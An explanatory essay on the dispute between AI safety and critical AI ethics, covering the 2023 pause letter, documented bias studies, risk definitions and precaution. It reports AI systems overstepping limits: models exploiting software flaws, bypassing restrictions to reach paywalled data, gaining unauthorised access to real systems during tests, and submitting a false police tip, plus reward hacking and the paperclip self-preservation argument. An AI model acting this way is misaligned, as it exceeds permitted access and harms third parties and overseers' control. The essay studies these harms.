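# AI Safety and Critical AI Ethics on Present and Future Harms

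## The two fields and how their dispute began

AI safety and AI ethics are two fields of research and advocacy that deal with the harm artificial intelligence can do. AI safety is research on keeping capable AI systems from causing serious harm through misalignment (when a system pursues goals its designers did not intend), misuse or loss of control. AI ethics is a wider field that studies fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems. Part of it, critical AI ethics, explains AI's harms in terms of power relations and draws on feminist, Black, decolonial and disability scholarship. The boundary between the fields is loose, since some authors define safety as reducing any harm from AI, a definition that includes most of AI ethics.

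Both fields want AI to do people good, but relations between them are poor. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who joined OpenAI for a year in 2022 to work on safety, once thought the two names meant roughly the same thing. Häggström recounts in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that Aaronson then learned the communities "despise each other", like the rival Judean liberation fronts in the Monty Python film. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, thinks the joke exaggerates the hostility, but by less than he would like.

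### AI safety: from philosophy to machine learning

Safety research began with philosophers and futurists, some years before engineers took an interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His extinction scenarios included one short paragraph on AI, in which people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. A badly chosen goal and the power to pursue it are enough to cause this disaster, even without malice. Bostrom ranked his sudden-extinction scenarios roughly by probability and put this one fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation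 in which humanity might be living. The ranking suggests how speculative the subject was at the time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, approached the same danger as a design problem. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he described the cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need. Later, in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), he warned that people tend to overestimate how well they understand AI and so may miss risks they should prepare for.

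Bostrom and Yudkowsky also wrote about problems that now belong to AI ethics. Their joint handbook chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, opens with the example of a bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the algorithm never sees anyone's race, yet its approval rate for Black applicants keeps falling, and in a test with ten equally qualified people it accepts the white applicants and rejects the Black ones. An auditor who could inspect the algorithm might discover that it relies on the addresses of people who used to live in poor areas, but if it is a complicated neural network, the auditor might never find out. The chapter's list of what society should demand of such systems (responsibility, transparency, auditability, predictability) would fit in at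 an AI ethics conference today.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky then turn to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is competent across many domains. An engineer who builds a toaster can picture the bread and the heating element and guard against what might go wrong. Even the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves, and could only trust that the moves would tend towards a win. A general AI would act in thousands of settings that nobody had pictured. Its designers would have to specify good behaviour by its distant consequences, roughly as "whatever does not harm humans", and the system would have to work out those consequences. Checking such a system means checking what it is trying to do, which is harder than looking for bugs.

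Effective altruism did much to shape the field of AI safety, as Roytburg and Miller describe in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). Members of this movement try to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many came to accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time because so many people may live in it. A researcher can work on AI accidents without being an effective altruist or a longtermist.

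The technical agenda took shape in 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of a machine learning system. They set out five research problems and illustrated each with a robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
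- Reward hacking: its reward depends on an environment free of messes, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask someone about every object.
- Safe exploration: while trying out mopping strategies, it puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: a habit it learned in an office turns out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

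None of the five problems requires a superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios often made discussion imprecise, and they preferred problems that people could study with experiments immediately. The paper contains no hostility to AI ethics. They named privacy, fairness and transparency as neighbouring topics with "both urgency and great promise", and expected useful overlap. The paper still had ties to the older tradition. One of its six co-authors was supported by a grant programme of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that would matter a good deal in 2023, and Roytburg and Miller read several of the five problems as engineering versions of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenarios.

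### AI ethics and its critical strand

AI ethics grew out of studies of systems that companies and public bodies were already using. In *Gender Shades*, one of the field's most cited papers, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined corporate computer vision systems. Klein and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Data Feminism for AI*, count it as intersectional feminist work, which looks at how gender combines with race, class and other differences. Researchers presented such studies at two specialised conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society).

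The two fields also tend to explain failure differently. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often look for a wrongly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at a sociotechnical system (the technology together with the people and institutions around it) that perpetuates old inequalities. The mortgage example fits both explanations. Someone gave the algorithm a poor target and misleading data, and the data were misleading because of where Black families had been able to live. The explanations are compatible, but the first leads to work on a better training objective, while the second leads to work on housing policy or to the question of whether the bank should use the algorithm at all.

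In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* at FAccT. The title refers to a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. They pointed out that a language model's training text can be enormous and still far from representative, and they warned against describing such models in ways that lead people to imagine a sentient being behind the output. Gebru and Mitchell had both worked at Google, and Klein and D'Ignazio cite them as examples of women whom the field pushed out for speaking about AI's harms. That history explains some of the anger in the dispute two years later.

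Critical AI ethics is only a part of the field, and tenant screening shows how it differs from technical fairness research. In the United States, automated screening services rate rental applicants by their eviction records, arrest records and credit scores. A technical fairness researcher might measure whether the ratings are wrong more often for Black applicants, and then adjust the model. Klein and D'Ignazio also ask why landlords can learn almost everything about their tenants, while tenants can hardly find out whether a landlord has a history of unfair evictions. Even a perfectly calibrated screening service would not satisfy them, because they would like designers to build systems that give tenants power.

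Feminist AI ethics is the strand of critical work that applies feminist theories of knowledge, power, care and consent to AI. It goes back at least to Alison Adam's book *Artificial Knowing* (1998), which used feminist theory of knowledge to argue that AI research was less universal than its researchers presumed. Klein and D'Ignazio call feminist papers "a small minority" even at FAccT. They quote a 2022 review of the conference's ethics research by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, which recommended more attention to people's experiences and to historical differences of power.

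Most counts of "AI ethics" papers do not separate the strands of the field. Roytburg and Miller, for instance, sorted 6,442 conference papers using lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, after a language model had screened the matches for relevance. This method groups a new technique for debiasing a classifier with a Black feminist critique of classification. Its results for "ethics" therefore describe the wider field and may not hold for the critics who led the quarrel of 2023.

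### The public quarrel of 2023

The dispute reached the newspapers in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and published on 28 March. The institute's founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, as Fortune (2023) reported, and the Musk Foundation was one of its major donors, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors. The signatories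 also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for technical safety research.

The open letter's call for a pause was narrower than many readers assumed. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers explained that they did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. The letter's concerns were broad, however, ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity and the "loss of control of our civilization". The first work cited in its first footnote was *Stochastic Parrots*.

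Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded within three days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had made themselves in 2021, but objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good proposals and turned attention to imagined machine minds. They blamed this on longtermism, one of seven linked ideologies that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group under the acronym TESCREAL. The letter, they wrote, addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and mass theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They called for regulation requiring companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, make it clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and be accountable for their products' outputs.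 They also wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say, including immigrants who face "digital border walls", workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs, artists, and gig workers.

"None" is too strong, because the pause letter does bring up propaganda, watermarking and liability. It also objects to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase that Gebru and colleagues quote with approval. But it doesn't mention data workers or artists whose work companies took for training, and on those points the criticism is fair. The two lists of policies overlap more than the tone of either text suggests. The larger disagreement is about what kind of thing GPT-4 was. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) identifies the probability of AI agents that people cannot control as one of the root differences between the camps. One side expects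 that such agents will eventually be possible, and the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Someone who thinks it negligible will naturally see a letter about it as a waste of public attention, or worse.

Some critics also had a grievance about credit and standing. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, a feminist essay in the journal Umbau, complained that the signatories posed as the first people to see the danger, when women, especially Black women, had been criticising the industry for years and had faced consequences for it.

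A second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed on 30 May. Its single sentence said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, and proposed no measures. According to the preamble, the organisers kept it short to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks and to see how many others shared it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The list was more mixed than its critics tended to allow, and also included the climate writer Bill McKibben and Marian Rogers Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI. The widely quoted statement did not mention the harms people were already feeling, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement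 Press Release* (2023) called it "crucial" to address them.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited about 150 representatives of states, companies, universities and civil society to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 for a summit on "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union called fairness, bias and privacy "critically important", but their agenda for action dealt with frontier models, which they thought capable of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop risk-based policies and support a research network. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also records an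 agreement that states would test new models before release, a scientific report led by Bengio, and a British AI Safety Institute. According to the summary, participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, but the results it lists include no comparable programme for current harms.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak, among them the Trades Union Congress, Amnesty International and Mozilla. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quotes its main passages. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks, and pointed instead to harms such as "being fired from your job by algorithm", unfair profiling for loans, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing.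 They asked for an "equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to such harms, and argued that dealing with present problems would also "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

The feminist criticism was more specific. In *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK’s AI Safety Summit*, Swali (2023) noted that the published programme mentioned "global inequalities" but never gender. Some of her examples were present harms, such as predictive models that missed liver disease more often in women than in men. Others came from the summit's own list of catastrophes. She pointed out that a bioweapon can damage fertility and that AI could help someone design a pathogen that attacks one sex. She wanted the delegates to keep the safety agenda and improve it by analysing frontier risks by gender.

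Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, one of the open letter's signatories, did attend both days as a civil society representative. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, warned ministers and company executives that a handful of firms were entrenching their control over the economy and social institutions.

### The setting by late 2026

People mostly used GPT-4, the model that set the threshold for the proposed pause, as a chatbot. By late 2026 companies had widely deployed far more capable agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The 2023 criticism that treated the new models as overhyped text generators has held up poorly. Critics' questions about who profits, who decides and who is harmed apply to capable models too, and if anything the models' success makes them more pressing.

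In policy, "safety" had become the more prominent label, partly because the summit and the institutes took the name. Bristow and colleagues distrust both labels. If "safety" means only preventing extinction, it excludes the harm to a person whom the police wrongly target because of a biased algorithm. "Ethics" is misleading too, since longtermism is itself an ethical position.

The term "AI safety" also covers actors who want different things. Seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, published safety policies just before the Bletchley summit and went on building more powerful models. Researchers use the term for technical work, such as the five problems described in *Concrete Problems* in 2016. Some people belong to both groups. Dario Amodei was a researcher at Google when he helped write that paper, and he signed the extinction statement as Anthropic's chief executive.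 Campaigners use the term too. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and it collected more than 134,000 signatures. The institute's declaration of March 2026 warns of machines replacing people and of power collecting in unaccountable institutions, which is similar to what Gebru and colleagues had told it three years earlier. The charge that "AI safety" serves the industry is easy to understand when it is made against a company that writes its own safety policy, but it needs a further argument when it is made against campaigners who want to outlaw that company's main project. Mitchell gave one such argument to Reuters in 2023, saying that the story told in the pause letter benefited the institute's supporters.

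## What counts as a present harm and what counts as a future risk

"Present harms" and "future risks" each cover several different things. In the 2023 dispute, people used the phrases as if they sorted harms by date, but much of the disagreement was about something else.

Critics usually divide the harms of existing systems into two kinds, as the researcher Kate Crawford popularised in a 2017 lecture. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds something valuable, such as a loan or medical treatment, from a person or group. The rejected applicants in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage example suffer this kind of harm. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans or stereotypes a group, or fails to recognise its members, whether or not anyone loses a resource. For example, an image generator might draw every surgeon as a man. Representational harms are harder to measure because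 institutions such as banks and hospitals don't keep records of them.

At the other end of the scale, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population over a wide area but allows eventual recovery. Its historical examples include the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. Existential risks, which Bostrom defined in 2002, allow no recovery, so they include a permanent totalitarian regime even if everyone survives. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is loose, since a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people and a popular recommendation algorithm can cause minor annoyance to that many. Presumably the harm to each person must also be grave.

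Bristow and colleagues note in their glossary that some critics use "existential" more broadly, for a threat to the existence of a particular person or community. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore still disagree about whether AI poses existential risks today.

### Several questions in one

People who compare "present harms" with "future risks" are comparing events that have happened with events that might happen. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists four meanings of "risk": an unwanted event that may happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. Her example of the last is a medical chatbot that gives wrong advice in 1% of consultations. If the average liability claim is $500,000, the risk is $5,000 per consultation. Such a chatbot could be in use today, so present systems carry risks as well as cause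 harms.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers using "near-term" and "long-term" conflated four questions: how advanced the AI system is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme. Even a simple system can have long-run effects. An algorithm in use today could entrench an inequality for generations, or change what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone mostly worked on such effects of fairly ordinary systems, because they thought other researchers had neglected them. Dividing the field's problems into "bias now" and "superintelligence later" leaves no obvious place for this work.

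The labels can also make people misunderstand what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether work on the danger was important and feasible yet, which a survey about timing can't settle.

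The dispute also concerns whether a harm can be undone, who is hurt, and what caused it. Whether a harm can be undone is separate from how bad it is. A wrongly refused loan may be ruinous, for example, but the bank can reverse its decision. A harm that looks small as an average over the population may fall almost entirely on one group. As for causes, Grey and Segerie distinguish misuse, where a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, from misalignment and from systemic risk, where the harm emerges as AI becomes part of an economy or a political system. They warn that most real cases mix these causes.

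Bristow and colleagues call the division into two camps a "false binary". In the caricature they describe, one camp cares about social harms, attributes them to social causes and dismisses recent AI progress as hype, while the other cares about extinction and treats it as a technical problem. Neither stereotype describes someone who expects very capable AI soon and also thinks that the power of AI companies is undemocratic. The time labels are inaccurate too, because bias will persist for the foreseeable future and AI that escapes control could do serious damage within a decade. "Near-term" can also sound short-sighted, and people who call their own work "long-term" are praising it.

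Bristow and colleagues worry about the binary because research on political conflict associates sorting people into exclusive groups with more destructive disputes. Such sorting also leaves fewer people willing to agree publicly with the other side. This is plausible for AI, though the paper offers little evidence about how many researchers fit the stereotypes, and it omits some references to protect individuals. Bristow and colleagues still think the camps differ about uncontrollable agents and about whose interests should come first.

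### The evidence for present harms

Grey and Segerie cite a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The database shows that harm is happening, but its growth partly reflects how closely journalists cover AI. Controlled studies provide better evidence about causes, and two older ones became models for later studies.

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled by gender and skin type. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Overall accuracy was around 90%, so a buyer who looked only at the average would have missed the problem. When Inioluwa Deborah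 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5% for Microsoft and 17% for IBM. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of them. The companies were evidently able to reduce the errors, and public embarrassment seems to have helped.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The program scored patients by how much their care was likely to cost. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black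 patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This is a clear allocative harm, even though the program did not use race as an input. Both fields' explanations fit, as in the mortgage example. The program optimised cost, which was easier to measure than illness, and cost was misleading because people had unequal access to medicine.

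Developers train language models not to voice prejudice, but a model that passes a direct test of prejudice can still fail an indirect one, much as people can. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues (2025) indirectly tested eight models that had received this training. They had the models pair words with social groups and choose between people in everyday decisions. The models reproduced common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, such as the association of men with science.

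Medical decisions show a similar pattern. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real. Each case had 32 versions that differed only in the description of the patient. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich, and often recommended basic tests or none for patients described as having low or middle incomes.

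Nobody was treated based on these answers, so the experiment established a risk in existing models. Obermeyer and colleagues, by contrast, had documented an algorithm that was already influencing patients' care. Companies have since replaced most of the models in both 2025 studies. The results are good evidence that bias survived the move from specialised programs to language models, but weaker evidence of how much remains in late 2026.

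### Three cases that fit neither side

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken the terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. But the company had earlier acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The lawsuit is largely a dispute over whether to blame the model, its user or the company.

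The death is a present harm by any definition. The behaviour his parents describe, a system going along with whatever a user seems to want, is also a standard worry in safety research. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A bad change to one model could therefore reach that many vulnerable people within a week, though the figure doesn't measure how many the chatbot harmed or helped.

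In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to make sexual deepfakes by undressing people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised pictures in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group could not tell from the sample how many of the pictures showed real people without their consent. Each request was misuse, but that term poorly describes the company's decision to offer the tool to millions of users with too few restrictions.

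The third case did almost no damage. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was running an automated test in which it had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

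Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police found the tip among the site's spam and that it had never reached an investigator. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the event. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticized the delay, which they put at two months.

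Safety researchers had predicted this type of accident ten years earlier in *Concrete Problems*, using the example of a cleaning robot with a wet mop. A critic of the industry can describe the accident just as well without mentioning the model's goals, by saying that a company let an unsupervised program act on other people's websites, wrote incomplete rules for it and took months to notice what it had done.

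The tip was one of several incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around restrictions to reach paywalled data. Anthropic called the real-world impact "minimal" and, in an explanation quoted by Fortune, attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. That explanation fits the paywall cases better than the police form, because no rule barred the model from using the form.

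More serious incidents had come to light in the summer. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that several of Anthropic's strongest models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. That misunderstanding does not fully explain the incidents, because when Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, its model Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. The company's September assessment called the actions misaligned but narrow, saying that the models stuck to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never concealed what they had done. Anthropic was judging its own product, though it published the transcript for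 others to examine.

| Question | Chatbot and self-harm | Sexual deepfakes | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| When? | Now, with a system in wide use | Now, and easier as image tools improve | Now, in a test; more capable agents could repeat it with worse results |
| How certain? | The death is certain; the chatbot's part in it is disputed | The images are certain; their total is an estimate | The action is certain; larger accidents of this kind are a forecast |
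| How severe? | Fatal for one person, with many others exposed | Serious for each victim, with a great many victims | Close to nil |
| How reversible? | Irreversible | Sites can delete images, but copies survive | Easily reversed once found |
| Who is hurt? | People in distress, some of them very young | Mostly women and girls | Potentially bereaved families and investigators |
| Model, user or institution? | All three are in dispute | Users, helped by the company's design | The model, with incomplete instructions and slow detection by the company |

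None of the three cases is catastrophic in Grey and Segerie's sense, and they can't be neatly ordered from "present" to "future". The death is more certain and much less reversible than the police tip, but researchers can learn more from the tip about what autonomous agents may do later. Someone who ranks harms by severity will therefore start with a different case from someone who wants an early warning.

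### Can present harms add up to an existential risk?

The cases so far treat each harm separately, but Kasirzadeh asks what happens when many such harms interact. She begins with the more familiar view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, that existential risk from AI is the risk of a single abrupt, large-scale disaster. The argument for this view usually rests on the claims that a system of any level of intelligence can have almost any final goal, and that almost any final goal gives a system reason to protect itself and acquire resources. A superintelligence told to make paperclips might therefore remove the people who could switch it off. As it gained computing power, it would get better at acquiring more, and humans would become less able to intervene.

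The accumulative hypothesis needs no superintelligence. Kasirzadeh builds it up roughly as follows:

1. Many different AI systems cause local disruptions, such as disinformation, data theft or lost jobs.
2. The disruptions spread along particular connections between economic, political and military systems.
3. They amplify one another. Surveillance provokes resistance, for example, and a government answers the resistance with more surveillance.
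4. Institutions gradually lose their capacity to correct mistakes, so each new shock does more damage than the last.
5. A triggering event that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse from which there is no recovery.

She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, whose figures aren't forecasts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and people can no longer tell real recordings from fake ones. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, and governments fail to coordinate because nobody trusts what they say. Riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

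If Kasirzadeh is right, the boundary between the two fields is in the wrong place. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. On the accumulative view, some of them might be, because the harms that critics document could be early stages of an existential catastrophe. Policy would also change, because Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risk, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, but a network of bodies for accumulative risk that monitor particular sectors and share data, as financial regulators do.

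Societies have collapsed many times without humanity going extinct or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, and points out how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since the world recovered. Grey and Segerie note the view that a collapse without recovery is possible but extremely improbable. The fifth step of the argument, which makes the risk existential, therefore has the least support. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version in which harms build up to a catastrophe, and that version is much easier to believe.

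Accumulated harms might also have permanent effects without causing a collapse. Surveillance and concentrated power could produce a regime that nobody can remove, or people could hand over so many decisions to machines that they lose the ability to take them back, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. The existential version of the hypothesis seems more plausible through these routes than through blackouts and riots.

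A second objection is that nobody can track so many small effects well enough to predict where they lead. Kasirzadeh considers the model's complexity an advantage, since the world is complex, and proposes monitoring and computer simulations to find the critical thresholds. Until someone finds them, almost any series of harmful events will fit the hypothesis. She also acknowledges that the hypothesis doesn't imply that every present harm contributes to the end of civilisation. The misclassification of women in *Gender Shades* does little to make a power grid fail, and the patients in Obermeyer's study deserved proper care whether or not their neglect would have led to a larger harm.

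### How much should "safety" cover?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, try to settle the boundary by defining AI safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. This definition covers work on biased hiring as much as work on rogue agents. They contrast it with a narrow definition, on which safety is about catastrophes from future systems, and find that many researchers endorse the broad definition in principle but follow the narrow one in practice. Wikipedia's entry on AI safety defines the field by harmful consequences in general, then adds a particular concern with existential risk.

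They argue, in part, that the broad definition describes the research better. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods rarely depend on how large the harm is. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained both. If safety concerns only future catastrophes, an experiment on a current model counts as safety research only if one assumes that its results will carry over to later systems. People who already believe in the catastrophes will assume this, and others will find their work left out. Under the narrow definition, the false police tip would count only as a sign of worse harms to come.

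They also argue that the broad definition would reduce harm more effectively, because a field that chooses projects purely by how much harm they prevent should do better than one that rules out most harms in advance. The broad definition would also bring more kinds of experts into policy discussions. They add that a narrow field lets companies talk about distant dangers while resisting rules for the products they sell. They want shared conferences, funders who don't insist on a connection to catastrophe, and no separation between "ethics" and "safety" teams inside companies.

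The first argument for the narrow definition is that an existential catastrophe is irreversible. As Grey and Segerie put it, people cannot learn from one and install better safeguards afterwards, so somebody has to work on prevention before there are any victims to study. A specialised field can develop methods for that and watch for the capabilities that would make a system dangerous. Its researchers can do this without dismissing other harms, just as cancer researchers can specialise without dismissing heart disease.

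Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it prevented the most harm, which they suspect it wouldn't. This reply assumes that the research community can compare, fairly and with some accuracy, a measured improvement in hospital care with a small reduction in the chance of extinction. But real funders and journals tend to prefer results they can check. If those in the broad field did the same, catastrophe research could be passed over even where it had more merit. The comparison is also a little unfair, because it sets a broad field whose members always pick the best project against a narrow one that overlooks some harms by design, when people in either kind of field would make mistakes.

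A research group can reasonably study only extreme risks, but defining "safety" that narrowly is harder to defend. If governments then consult only that group on "AI safety" policy, they exclude people who understand discrimination or deepfakes because of a label. Calling the specialised work "catastrophic risk research" would avoid much of this problem, though it would not satisfy Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who object to a separate discipline under any name.

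Even their broad definition leaves out much of critical AI ethics. They place questions about power and legitimacy largely outside safety, because people don't naturally frame them in terms of harm. One example is the imbalance between landlords and tenants that troubles Klein and D'Ignazio.

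## Precaution and who must prove that a system is safe

People have to decide what to do about a danger before the evidence is complete. Asbestos is the standard example of the risk of waiting, because by the time scientists had established that it causes lung disease, it was too late to protect many of the people who had breathed it in. Under the precautionary principle, serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved that the harm will occur. AI safety researchers and critical AI ethicists both reason this way, usually without naming the principle, and they ask almost the same thing of AI companies.

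### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has no agreed wording. The OECD cites a count of at least 19 definitions, two of which are quoted far more often than the rest. At the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where the environment faces serious or irreversible damage. This is a weak version of the principle because it removes one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't oblige anyone to act.

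About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in Wisconsin in 1998. They said people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even when science has not fully established cause and effect. Whoever proposes an activity, they said, should bear the burden of proof. They also wanted the decision process to be "open, informed and democratic", to include the people it might affect, and to consider every alternative, including not going ahead.

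Philosophers have tried to make such statements more precise by splitting them into adjustable parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a general form by Alan Randall with three adjustable thresholds: once the evidence for a threat and the seriousness of the threat both pass their thresholds, the response must be stronger than a set minimum. With the burden of proof added, there are four things to settle:

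- Harm: how bad must the possible outcome be, and must it be irreversible?
- Evidence: is a plausible scientific argument enough, or must there be a test result or a victim?
- Remedy: should the response be more research, a safety condition, a delay or a ban?
- Burden of proof: who has to produce the evidence, and to what standard?

How strong the evidence must be depends on the action it is meant to justify. Weak evidence may be enough to make a company publish its test results, for example, but not enough to close the company down.

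According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reversing the burden of proof usually means requiring proof of safety up to a set standard. Opponents sometimes assume it means proving absolute safety, which nobody can do. Having to make a case for safety before selling a product also gives a company a reason to test it. If the company may sell the product until somebody else proves harm, it has a reason not to look for harm.

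### Both fields put the burden on the developer

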